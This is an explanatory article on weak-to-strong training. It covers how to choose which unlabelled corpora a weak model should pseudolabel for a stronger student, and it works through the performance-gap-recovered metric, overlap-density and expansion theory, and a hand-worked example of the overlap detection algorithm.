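# Choosing which corpora to label when a weaker model supervises a stronger one

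## What does it mean to choose corpora for a weak labeller?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model (the weak model, or labeller) labels a set of examples, and a more capable model (the strong model, or learner) learns from those labels. A label that a model predicts is called a pseudolabel, and it may be wrong. A true label comes from a person, a verifier program or an existing answer key, and researchers treat it as correct. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak model that labelled its training data, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. How accurate it becomes depends on the two models, the training method and which texts the weak model labelled.

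Suppose a team wants a model that reads a passage and a claim and judges whether the passage supports the claim. The team has a small language model that does this passably after training on a few thousand true labels from encyclopedia articles, and a much larger model that hasn't been trained on the task. It also has five corpora of 100,000 unlabelled passage-claim pairs each, drawn from encyclopedia articles, news reports, school reading tests, forum threads and scientific abstracts. The budget covers labelling 50,000 pairs, a tenth of the total. The finished model will be used on scientific abstracts.

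The team must choose how many examples to label from each of the five corpora, up to 50,000 in total. The best allocation is the one that makes the large model most accurate on abstracts after training, and it may use one corpus or several. This problem is source selection, where a source is any supply of unlabelled examples that can be sampled separately from the rest. It is difficult because the team cannot measure the model's accuracy until after a training run, and doing so requires true labels on abstracts, of which the team may have very few.

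### The experiment behind the setting

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setting as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves, which nobody can yet study directly. To create the weak supervisor, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels. They then used it to label examples it had not trained on, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on true labels. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, which is roughly what the large model can achieve on the task when label quality doesn't limit it.

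From the three accuracies they computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the strong model trained on its pseudolabels scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, the strong model has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, a PGR of 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

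Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They used 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train a reward model (a model that predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer). When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling it recovered roughly 10 per cent. On chess it recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the strong model's confident predictions, even where they contradict the pseudolabel, raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor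 and the largest student.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons the analogy may overstate how well the method will work. Today's models were pretrained on text that already contains human-level work on such tasks, so that ability may be easier to elicit than a superhuman one. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than current models imitate the errors of small models.

OpenAI released the code and offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman systems (*Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2023). EleutherAI then found weak-to-strong generalization consistently on 21 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, both open models, though most of the changes it tried to the training method did not help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its regression framework, plain training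 on weak labels does not yield a consistent estimate of the target, so adding more data of the same kind does not eliminate the error.

The work has since spread to reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes its own answers and learns from a small expert model's assessments. Training on mathematics alone raised the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 38.9 to 56.5 per cent. But according to the survey in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), weak supervision usually recovers only part of the gap.

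Researchers have also given the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine Claude agents try to improve the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23; the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, when applied to other tasks, reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, one of the discovered methods gained half a point, which was within the noise. A high PGR on one dataset and one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another pair.

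Nearly all of this work varies the training method and takes the dataset as given. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) varied the data instead. They asked the question that the team with five corpora faces: which sources should come first, given a limited budget for unlabelled points?

### Reading the PGR when corpora differ

The PGR suits comparisons of training methods on one dataset, but it can mislead when the team is choosing between datasets, because each dataset has its own ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) defines the ceiling as the accuracy of the strong model after training on true labels for the same fine-tuning data. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on the team's test set of abstracts. With forum threads as training data, the large model reaches 70 and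 its ceiling is 75, a PGR of 67 per cent. With abstracts, it reaches 72 and its ceiling is 84, a PGR of 50 per cent. The abstracts produce the better model despite their lower PGR. To choose a source, the team should therefore compare 70 with 72 on a common test set. They can still use the PGR to examine how much wrong labels lower accuracy, which here is 12 points with abstracts and only 5 with forum threads.

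The PGR is also easy to confuse with recovery, a similar measure with a different baseline. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports recovery, which measures improvement over the strong model's accuracy before any training on the task, whereas the PGR measures improvement over the weak model's accuracy. In one of the paper's settings, averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks, the weak model scored 43.1 per cent. The strong model scored 73.8 per cent untrained, 74.7 after training on unfiltered pseudolabels and 81.2 after training on true labels. These scores give a recovery of 12 per cent but a PGR of 83 per cent, almost all of which comes from the strong model's accuracy before it was trained on any pseudolabels. Measuring what a corpus contributed therefore requires the untrained score as well.

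### What the budget pays for

The statement "The budget covers 50,000 pairs" leaves unclear what is scarce. It could be any of four things, and the best choice of corpora depends on which.

Collecting the text may be the expensive part, because it needs a licence, a crawl or extensive cleaning. In that case, each pair drawn from a poor corpus wastes money, and the team cannot learn which corpora are poor without paying to draw from them. Shin and colleagues frame the problem this way.

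In other cases, the team already has the text, and the expense is running the weak model. This expense is minor when a small model makes short classifications, but it grows when the weak model has to write out long solutions before it answers. In the cost analysis of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the weak model's passes over the examples make up most of the total, and the small network that then scores each pseudolabel for reliability adds almost nothing. With this kind of budget, the team can inspect all five corpora for topic, length and duplicates before it labels anything. Discarding bad pseudolabels later saves no labelling money, because the weak model has already run.

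If training the large model is the bottleneck, the team can have the weak model label all 500,000 pairs and then choose 50,000 for training. This is the easiest case, because the team has the weak model's confidence on every pair before choosing.

The remaining item is people's time, which changes the problem most because people supply the true labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to split a budget between true labels at one dollar each and pseudolabels at ten cents each, in a made-up currency. They trained Llama 3 8B first on pseudolabels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on true labels, and averaged the results over five classification tasks. Up to $64, it was best to buy only pseudolabels, so 640 pseudolabels were better than 64 true labels. Between $256 and $512, a mixture was best, and from $1,024 up, it was best to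 buy only true labels. A team whose budget puts it in the last stage has no use for a weak labeller, so it doesn't need to choose corpora for one. The thresholds are specific to those models and tasks (larger models needed fewer true labels), so they aren't reliable for planning, but the order of the three stages is plausible elsewhere.

The same experiments show why the word "label" can mislead in this literature. In active learning, the study of which examples to have labelled, it usually means a true label that somebody buys. In weak-to-strong work it mostly means a pseudolabel. The two kinds of label call for different examples. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the true labels on the examples about which the strong model was least certain after its first stage of training. At a budget of about $257 this gave 79 per cent accuracy against 77 without it, a difference no larger than the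 spread between random seeds, but the idea is sound, because a correct answer is most useful where the model doesn't have one. If the same rule is applied to the weak model's own uncertainty to choose examples for pseudolabelling, it selects those the weak model is most likely to get wrong. Advice about a "labelling budget" in one literature therefore can't be applied to the other without checking which kind of label it means.

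### Three separate decisions

Choosing corpora is easy to confuse with two related choices. The first is example filtering, which keeps or drops individual examples after the team has collected them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take a fixed pool of weakly labelled examples and try to keep those whose pseudolabels are correct. Filtering can improve the sample the team drew from the forum threads, but it cannot add abstracts if the team never sampled any.

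A team with several weak models, or several prompts for one model, must also decide which to use as supervisors or how to weight them. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that choosing the most accurate supervisor can fail for linear learners under squared error, because the student absorbs the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their small example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's expected squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

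That result shows what can happen, but the problem may be milder in practice. Jeon and colleagues let the strong model learn how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it mostly settled on the most accurate one. But the weak models differed mainly in their random seed, so they probably made similar kinds of error, leaving accuracy as the main difference between them.

The three decisions interact, since a corpus that is useless with one supervisor may be valuable with another that can handle its vocabulary. In the running case, the supervisor is fixed and filtering comes later, so the remaining decision is which corpora to label.

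### Why the usual rules do not settle it

One rule of thumb is to choose the cleanest corpus, where the weak model makes the fewest mistakes. For the team this means encyclopedia articles, since the weak model was trained on them. But a corpus can be clean because it is easy, in which case the strong model can learn little from it that the weak model doesn't already know. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) has evidence of this from mathematics questions graded for difficulty from 1 to 5. As the researchers filtered more strictly for reliable labels, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the less common topics shrank most. Past a certain strictness, the strong model got worse. The researchers were filtering one pool rather than choosing among corpora, but a preference for clean corpora would also favour easier material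 and more common topics.

The kind of error a weak labeller makes also matters, and an accuracy figure does not show it. In early experiments with artificial supervisors, Burns and colleagues found signs that the strong model generalizes better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. Scattered mistakes on forum threads might therefore do less damage than a consistent mistake on encyclopedia articles, such as accepting any claim that shares enough words with the passage.

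The other rule is to take the corpus most like the target, here the scientific abstracts. This is good advice when the labels are correct, but with pseudolabels the weak model also has to be able to label the corpus, and it may not have been trained on anything similar. Jeon and colleagues trained weak models on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection and had them label corrupted versions of such images, with 19 types of corruption. The strong model was trained and tested on the same type of corrupted image, so its training data matched the target very closely. In 11 of the 19 cases it still ended up worse than its supervisor, which shows that a close match is not enough. The experiment did not include a rival corpus, so it does not show that clean photographs would have made better training data.

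One rule therefore leads the team to choose encyclopedia articles and the other to choose abstracts, and each can go wrong in a known way. Neither rule gives a reason to choose the news reports, the reading tests or the forum threads, which are partly familiar to the small model and partly beyond it. Shin and colleagues argue that the team should look for this mixture, provided that it occurs within single examples. They rank corpora by overlap density, the share of examples that contain both a cue that either model can use and a cue that only the strong model can use.

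## Why would one corpus teach a strong model more than another?

In their overlap account, Shin and colleagues define an easy pattern as a cue that either model can use, and a hard pattern as a cue that only the strong model can use. An example with both patterns is an overlap point, and an example with only one is an easy-only or hard-only point. For simplicity, they leave out examples with neither.

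Suppose the team's scientific abstracts report drug trials, and the claim to check is always "The trial showed that the drug reduced deaths." The small model can match plain statements but can't interpret statistics. The large model can make sense of a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups. If its 95 per cent interval includes 1, the trial has not shown a difference. The correct answer for all three of these passages is "not supported", but the small model can't label them equally well:

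| Kind of point | Passage | Small model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | The drug did not reduce deaths. | Usually right |
| Overlap | The drug did not reduce deaths (hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.84 to 1.15). | Usually right |
| Hard-only | Hazard ratio for death 0.98, interval 0.84 to 1.15. | Little better than a guess |

The words "did not reduce deaths" in the overlap passage are enough for the small model to label it correctly. The large model then trains on that label and the whole passage, including the interval. After many such pairs, some with intervals that include 1 and some with intervals entirely below it, the large model can learn which kind of interval goes with which label. It can then use the interval to judge the hard-only passage, which the small model can't do.

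Easy-only passages are labelled as well as overlap passages but lack the hard pattern, while hard-only passages contain it but are labelled poorly. Shin and colleagues assume that the weak model's error rate on all points with an easy pattern, e1, is much lower than its error rate on hard-only points, e2. If e1 is 5 per cent and e2 is 45 per cent, the weak model labels 285 of 300 overlap points correctly, but only 165 of 300 hard-only points. If the errors were random, the number of examples needed to learn a two-way distinction would grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so one overlap point would be worth about 81 hard-only points. The effective sample size for learning a hard pattern is therefore the number of overlap points, however large the corpus is.

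### How correct labels can fix wrong ones

However, a weak model's errors are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the weak model is a fixed function of its input, so if it mislabels a passage, it gives that passage the same wrong label every time. More copies of the passage will not average the error away, and a large enough strong model could in principle reproduce every mistake. They explain why strong models often don't by looking at the examples near each mistake.

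The neighbours of a text might be its fluent paraphrases. A classifier is robust at a text if it gives the text and nearly all its neighbours the same label. If many wrongly labelled texts have correctly labelled neighbours, a robust model that copies the wrong labels must also contradict the correct labels nearby, which raises its training error. Expansion measures how well the wrongly and correctly labelled texts connect. It is high when every sizeable set of texts in one group has neighbours that make up a large share of the other.

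Lang and colleagues checked this on IMDb film reviews. Their weak labeller was a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and labelled each review by whichever occurred more often. The student was a linear classifier trained on text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model. For negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11 per cent of the time, measured expansion was 0.85, and the student's error was 4 per cent. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33 per cent of the time, expansion was only 0.50, and the student's error was 35 per cent, slightly worse than the rule's. Two classes in one dataset are limited evidence. The expansion figures may also be too high, because finding the worst-connected set exactly is intractable and the researchers searched only the sets that repeated training runs produced.

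The example also shows that the same reviews can be useful training data for one student and useless for another. A classifier that works from word counts alone could fit the rule perfectly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word, and it would learn nothing else from the reviews.

Shin and colleagues apply expansion to two particular groups: overlap points with correct weak labels, and hard-only points with wrong ones. Their theorem, for the examples of a given class, is:

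error on hard-only points ≤ d + e2 − 2 × c × e2 × (1 − a − r)

- d is how often the strong model disagrees with the weak model on hard-only points.
- e2 is the weak model's error rate on hard-only points.
- c is the expansion between the two groups.
- a is how often the strong model disagrees with the weak model on correctly labelled overlap points.
- r is the share of those overlap points at which the strong model is not robust.

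To see where the bound comes from, suppose there are 1,000 hard-only passages and e2 = 0.4, so the weak model mislabels 400 of them. Let d = 0.32, a = 0.05 and r = 0. The strong model is right on 95 per cent of the correctly labelled overlap points. If c = 0.8, it must be right on at least 0.8 × 95 = 76 per cent of the 400 mislabelled passages, so it corrects at least 304 of them. It disagrees with the weak model on 320 passages, so at most 16 can be new mistakes. It therefore makes at most 400 − 304 + 16 = 112 errors, a rate of 0.112.

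With c = 0.4, the theorem guarantees only 152 corrections. The other 168 disagreements could all be new mistakes, so the bound on the strong model's error is 0.416, which is worse than the 0.4 it would get by copying the weak model. The strong model might still do better than the weak one, but with these values the theorem guarantees that only when c is above about 0.42.

### Where overlap density comes in

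Overlap density does not appear in this bound. Every quantity in the bound is a rate within one group, so a corpus with 50 overlap points out of 5,000 could have the same values as one with 2,500 out of 5,000. The theorem also takes the trained model as given and does not show that training would produce such a model.

Density matters at that earlier stage. With only 50 overlap points, the strong model may not learn to use the intervals at all, and both a and r will be high on new examples. A small sample may also cover few of the ways abstracts report results, leaving many hard-only passages with no similar example in the training data. High density makes a fixed budget more likely to yield enough overlap points with enough variety.

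The gain from the correction also depends on the test set. In their appendix, Shin and colleagues calculate it as the share of test points that are hard-only multiplied by the fall in error on those points. If 30 per cent of the team's test pairs are hard-only and the error on them falls from 0.4 to 0.112, overall accuracy rises by 8.6 points, assuming the two models do equally well on the rest. If only 2 per cent are hard-only, the same correction adds about 0.6 points.

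The theorem assumes a single distribution, but the team may train on one corpus and test on another. In that case the overlap points also need to contain the hard pattern that the test corpus requires. Forum threads, for example, might often combine a plain statement with sarcasm. Their overlap density would then be high, but training on them would teach the large model to recognise sarcasm and do little to help it with hazard ratios. The team can't use density alone to distinguish such a corpus from news reports that explain medical statistics in plain words.

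### Tests with a controlled share of overlap points

Shin and colleagues tested the account on 19 language datasets, following the procedure of Burns and colleagues. The weak model was Qwen1.5 0.5B. The strong model was a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the internal activations of Llama 3 8B as input and leaves Llama's weights fixed. An algorithm flagged the likely overlap points without using true labels. The researchers then varied the share of flagged points in the training set from none to all, and compared the results with the weak model and the strong ceiling.

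They repeated the experiment on nine datasets from WRENCH, a weak-supervision benchmark in which several rough rules vote on each label. This time the weak model was Snorkel, a program that combines the votes, and the strong model was a small four-layer neural network.

The strong model generally became more accurate as the flagged share rose, though how much varied between datasets. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. The strong model did worse than the weak model when there were too few overlap points or too many false flags. It matched or slightly exceeded the weak model in a middle regime, and it came close to the strong ceiling when there were plenty of overlap points and the flags were accurate.

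A high overlap share sometimes meant a smaller training set. The algorithm flagged only about 663 of the 5,000 examples from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can recognise a paraphrase, so a training set made up entirely of flagged examples could be no larger than that. Any benefit from the higher share then has to make up for the discarded examples. A team that draws 50,000 pairs from a naturally denser corpus doesn't have to shrink its training set this way, so the experiment may understate the benefit of choosing such a corpus.

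The way the algorithm sorts examples could also make the effect look larger than it is. It classes an example as hard-only when the weak model has low confidence in its label. On a dataset of chatbot preferences from Anthropic, about 90 per cent of the unflagged examples were hard-only, so raising the flagged share mostly replaced labels the weak model doubted with labels it was confident in. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from cleaner labels, whether or not the examples contained a hard pattern.

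Experiments on synthetic data separate these two explanations. Shin and colleagues generated points with 20 easy and 20 hard features, then trained two logistic regressions, with the hard features set to zero for the weak model. As they added overlap points, five at a time, the strong model improved most on hard-only test points, where the weak model could only guess. Adding only easy-only points did not raise accuracy on hard-only points, so clean labels were not enough in this setting. Adding only hard-only points did not help either, because their labels were too poor. The researchers built the data to fit their assumptions, so the experiments test their reasoning but do not show how often real text has the same structure.

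They also tested whether overlap is a property of the data or of how one model represents it. They flagged points using the activations of the four-layer network, then trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the resulting mixtures and found a similar trend. This suggests that a corpus may keep some of its value when the team changes the strong model, although whether a pattern is easy or hard still depends on what the two models can do.

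### What happens during training

The expansion bound applies to a finished classifier, so it can't show that ordinary training would find one. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that training can find one in a simplified image task. Each input has three patches, two with signals related to the label and one with random noise. The weak model is linear, and the strong model is a two-layer network. A hard signal can appear in either of two opposite forms for the same label. A linear model can't learn both, so whatever its weights, it gets exactly half of the points that contain only hard signals wrong. The two-layer network can use some of its units for one form and some for the other.

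Each correctly labelled example with a hard signal moves the network's weights towards using that signal, and each mislabelled example moves them away. The labels on hard-only points are right only half the time, so their effects roughly cancel, and the overlap points determine the direction. The proof requires the overlap share to exceed both the hard-only share, by a constant factor, and a threshold that depends on the noise.

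Here the result does depend on overlap density. With signal strength and noise fixed, the bound on hard-only error falls exponentially with n × p², where n is the number of pseudolabelled examples and p is the share of them that are overlap points. By this measure, 10,000 examples at 40 per cent overlap are equivalent to 40,000 at 20 per cent, although the second set contains twice as many overlap points. The exact exponent is specific to this toy problem, but the result gives a reason to prefer a dense corpus to a larger one with the same number of overlap points.

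Oh and colleagues find that training behaves differently depending on how much data there is:

- **Data-scarce regime.** The network fits its training labels mostly by memorizing the noise in each example. If n × p² is above a threshold, it also learns the hard signal and has a low test error, even though it has fitted the wrong labels too (benign overfitting). Below a similar threshold, its test error is at least 0.12 times the hard-only share, however long it trains within the limits of the proof (harmful overfitting).
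- **Data-abundant regime.** The network learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. If training stops early enough, it predicts the true label even for the training examples that the weak model got wrong. In simulations, further training undid this. The likely reason is that once the network fits the correctly labelled examples, they have little further effect on its weights, and the mislabelled hard-only examples take over. The researchers did not prove this last part.

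In one simulation, 30 per cent of the points were overlap points and 30 per cent were hard-only, and the weak model scored 85.1 per cent. A strong model trained on 75 pseudolabelled examples finished close to that score. With 2,000 examples, it finished above the weak model. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse.

A test on modified images of handwritten digits, with some digits darkened to make them hard, showed the same pattern more weakly. The strong model was 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. The strong model's scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across five runs, so those differences could be partly chance.

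These results make corpora harder to compare, because a good corpus may look useless if the sample is too small, and a large one may look bad if training goes on too long. The team should therefore compare corpora at the size it plans to use, and check accuracy during training as well as at the end.

### Does the strong model already know the hard pattern?

The strong model in that proof starts from random weights. A large language model starts with what it learned in pre-training, which may include how to interpret hazard ratios. If so, the pseudolabelled corpus might not need to contain the hard pattern.

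Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this possibility using the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful across many tasks, whereas vocabulary and grammar are easier but specific to the language. A small teacher can supply the vocabulary and grammar, and a pretrained student already has the reasoning. In their mathematical version, the correct answer is the sum of an easy and a hard component. After one training step, the teacher has learned only the easy component. The student starts with the hard component and has both after one step on the teacher's labels. Training on those labels for too long can make it forget the hard one.

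The same paper proves that a student can beat its teacher without any hard pattern. In a linear model, the teacher may fit the noise in its training data because its regularization, the penalty on large weights, is too weak. A student with a suitable penalty can then smooth out some of the teacher's errors. A student's gain over its teacher therefore doesn't prove that the corpus contained overlap points.

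A more recent version, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), gives the student less of a head start. Pre-training has narrowed the relevant feature down to a small region of the input space, but the student still has to find the feature. If the weak model is a specialist in the target task and nearly all of the training inputs come from the task's region, the number of examples the student needs grows as the 3/2 power of the small region's dimension, rather than with the much larger dimension of the whole input space. Inputs from elsewhere limit how accurately the student can learn the feature.

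"Surpassing the weak model" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of the literature. In the proof, the student surpasses the specialist by learning its task while keeping other abilities that the specialist lacks, not by learning the target feature more accurately. This result is useful, but it does not explain why a strong model corrects its supervisor's mistakes on the supervisor's own task.

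Evidence from real language models also suggests that pre-training matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pre-training checkpoints from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their weak supervisors, but this ability emerged fairly sharply as pre-training progressed. However, the experiment varied the student and not the corpus. A student may need pre-training to represent a hard pattern and still need overlap points to learn what that pattern implies about the label.

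### Would the rival account favour a different corpus?

One corpus could teach a strong model more than another, but the two accounts of why disagree about text that contains only easy cues. Suppose one corpus consists of abstracts that state their findings in plain words with no statistics, and another consists of news reports that give both. On the overlap account, the team should label the news reports. If the large model can already interpret the statistics and only needs to learn what the task is, the plain abstracts could work just as well, or even better because they are closer to the target. Neither account recommends a corpus of bare statistics that the small model can't label.

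The choice of corpus depends on whether a model that has a feature will also use it. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that their proof, like that of Moniri and Hassani, covers the student's internal features and not the final layer that turns them into a prediction. They explain that if the weak model's labels contain no information about a feature, refitting the final layer on those labels would push the feature's weight towards zero, so the student would still have the feature but its answers would no longer depend on it.

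Overlap points offer a way around this problem. When a plain statement and a statistic appear together, the statistic goes with the correct label, so the final layer can learn to give it weight. The language experiments of Shin and colleagues fit an explanation that combines the two accounts, in which pre-training supplies the feature and the corpus connects it to the label. Their linear probe could not change Llama's activations, so any hard pattern it used must have come from pre-training. The overlap points could teach the probe how much weight to give that pattern.

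The case for easy, on-task text is strongest when the strong model can already do most of the task. In the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, the strong model was far more accurate than its supervisor before any training. Such a model already connects hard patterns to answers, so the main risk is that poor labels will damage that connection.

No experiment in these papers answers this question for pretrained models. Shin and colleagues tested easy-only data separately only on synthetic points, with a student that had no pretraining. Neither Moniri and Hassani nor Awano and Suzuki compared corpora. A direct test would train one copy of a pretrained model on an easy-only corpus and another on an overlap-rich corpus of equal size and label accuracy, then measure both on hard-only examples. Until then, the team can test the large model, before training it on either corpus, on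 a few abstracts that report only statistics and for which the team has true labels. If the model already does well on them, overlap density is a weaker reason to choose the news reports.

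## How can the useful examples be recognised without true labels?

Shin and colleagues' detection algorithm looks for overlap points, which have both an easy and a hard pattern, without using true labels. It scores examples on two indirect signs. The weak model should have low confidence on an example with no easy pattern, and an example with a hard pattern should resemble other examples that have one. The weak model's accuracy can't separate overlap points from easy-only points, because the model labels both equally well.

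### The two cuts

The weak model's confidence in an example is the probability it assigns to its own answer. With two possible answers, this lies between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence, splits the list in two, and treats all the examples in the lower-confidence part as hard-only. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) describes these examples more cautiously, as points "likely to be dominated by the challenging patterns".

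The high side of the first cut contains both easy-only and overlap points. The algorithm compares each of these points with every example in the hard-only group and keeps the greatest similarity as its score. It then sorts the points by score, cuts again, and flags those above the cut as overlap points. The flagged share of the whole corpus is the detected overlap density, which can differ from the true density.

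In the basic version, the similarity of two examples is the absolute value of their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching features). For the language experiments, Shin and colleagues used the absolute cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the two lists of numbers and ignores their size. They applied it to last-layer activations, the numbers a network computes just before its answer, because these gave clearer signals than the raw inputs. They also tried Euclidean distance, and the mean, median and 75th percentile in place of the maximum. The activations should come from a model that can represent the hard pattern. For example, a model that can't interpret hazard ratios may not give similar activations to passages that report them.

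Change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where the average of a series shifts, determines where to cut the sorted list of scores. In its usual form, the method calculates the average score on each side of every possible cut, then adds up the squared distances of the scores from their own side's average. It uses the cut with the smallest total, which usually falls in a wide gap between scores if there is one.

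### Ten passages worked by hand

Suppose the team runs the algorithm on ten passages, each paired with the claim "The trial showed that the drug reduced deaths." The scores are invented.

| | Passage | Patterns it contains | Confidence | Greatest similarity to passages 1–4 | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.84 to 1.15. | Hard | 0.52 | – | Hard-only |
| 2 | Hazard ratio 0.71, interval 0.58 to 0.87. | Hard | 0.55 | – | Hard-only |
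| 3 | Difference in deaths 0.4 points, p = 0.61. | Hard | 0.58 | – | Hard-only |
| 4 | Deaths fell in some hospitals and rose in others. | Neither | 0.61 | – | Hard-only |
| 5 | Hospitals varied, but the drug did not reduce deaths. | Easy | 0.83 | 0.74 | Overlap |
| 6 | The drug did not reduce deaths (hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.84 to 1.15). | Both | 0.88 | 0.81 | Overlap |
| 7 | The drug reduced deaths (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.55 to 0.86). | Both | 0.90 | 0.78 | Overlap |
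| 8 | The drug did not reduce deaths (p = 0.55). | Both | 0.94 | 0.70 | Overlap |
| 9 | The drug did not reduce deaths. | Easy | 0.96 | 0.33 | Easy-only |
| 10 | The drug reduced deaths. | Easy | 0.97 | 0.29 | Easy-only |

Without a cut, the squared distances of the ten confidences from their average add up to 0.310. A cut between passages 4 and 5 reduces the total to 0.019. Moving the cut one place earlier or later gives 0.095 or 0.067, so the algorithm cuts after passage 4.

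The algorithm then scores the other six passages. Passage 6 might have similarities of 0.81, 0.72, 0.55 and 0.30 to the four low-confidence passages, so its score is the highest of these, 0.81. The six scores are 0.29, 0.33, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81. The cut falls between 0.33 and 0.70, so the algorithm flags the four passages above it.

The detected overlap density is 40 per cent, but the true density is 30 per cent. Passage 4 is ambiguous but contains no hard pattern. Once it is in the hard-only group, the algorithm uses it as an example of a hard pattern and flags passage 5 because the two are similar.

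### What the theorem guarantees

Shin and colleagues prove that the similarity score separates the two kinds of point in an idealised case. Each example is a list of d numbers, some for easy features and the rest for hard ones. Within each class, points of each kind follow a Gaussian distribution around an average, with the same variance c in every dimension. The average for overlap points has both an easy part and a hard part. The average for easy-only points is the same but with the hard part set to zero, and the average for hard-only points has the easy part set to zero instead.

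Let m be the sum of the squared entries in the hard part of the average. An overlap point's inner product with a hard-only point is, on average, exactly m greater than an easy-only point's. The easy features add nothing to this gap, because the hard-only average is zero on those features.

They do add noise. Under these assumptions, the difference between the two scores has variance 3cm + 2c²d, so every extra dimension makes the scores harder to separate, even if it has nothing to do with the hard pattern. The theorem bounds the probability that an easy-only point scores at least as high as an overlap point:

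probability of the wrong order ≤ exp(−min(3m² / (16dc² + 18cm), m / (8c)))

The bound can be very loose. The synthetic experiments used 40 dimensions and a variance of 5. With those values and an m of 20, the bound would be 0.93, although a coin toss would give 0.5. The variance formula suggests that the actual rate would be about a third. To bring the bound down to 0.05, m would have to be about 180.

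The guarantee also leaves out much of what the algorithm does in practice:

- **Confidence.** The theory sets the easy features of hard-only points to exactly zero, so the weak model's confidence is exactly 0.5 and a fixed cut there finds every such point. With Gaussian noise in those features, the confidences would spread upwards from 0.5 and could mix with the others.
- **Class.** The proof compares points of the same class. Between opposite classes the average gap changes sign, which is a good reason for the algorithm to take absolute values.
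- **The maximum.** The theorem concerns one randomly drawn hard-only point, but the algorithm takes the greatest similarity to any of them. An easy-only example therefore has hundreds of chances to score high by luck.
- **Representation.** The proof uses inner products of features that divide neatly into easy and hard. It doesn't cover cosine similarity, and a language model's activations need not divide that way.

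The theorem supports the idea behind the score, but it can't tell the team how many flags to trust on real text.

### What share of a corpus gets flagged?

On the 19 language datasets, the flagged share ranged from 13 to 77 per cent. The table shows both extremes and a dataset in between, averaged over 20 runs on 5,000 examples each. The task in Amazon Polarity is to classify product reviews as positive or negative, and in HellaSwag it is to choose the ending that best continues a short scene. PAWS is the paraphrase dataset.

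| Dataset | Hard-only | Easy-only | Flagged as overlap | Flagged share of all examples | Flagged share after the confidence cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 407 | 744 | 3,850 | 77% | 84% |
| HellaSwag | 2,957 | 499 | 1,545 | 31% | 76% |
| PAWS | 2,529 | 1,808 | 663 | 13% | 27% |

Amazon Polarity and HellaSwag differ in detected overlap density almost entirely because of the confidence cut, which kept 92 per cent of the Amazon reviews but only 41 per cent of the HellaSwag examples. The similarity cut then flagged similar shares of the remaining examples, 84 and 76 per cent. Ranking corpora by detected overlap density therefore partly ranks them by the weak model's confidence, which makes it similar to choosing the cleanest corpus. The similarity cut can also matter. The weak model was confident about more examples in PAWS than in HellaSwag, but the algorithm flagged fewer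 than half as many in PAWS.

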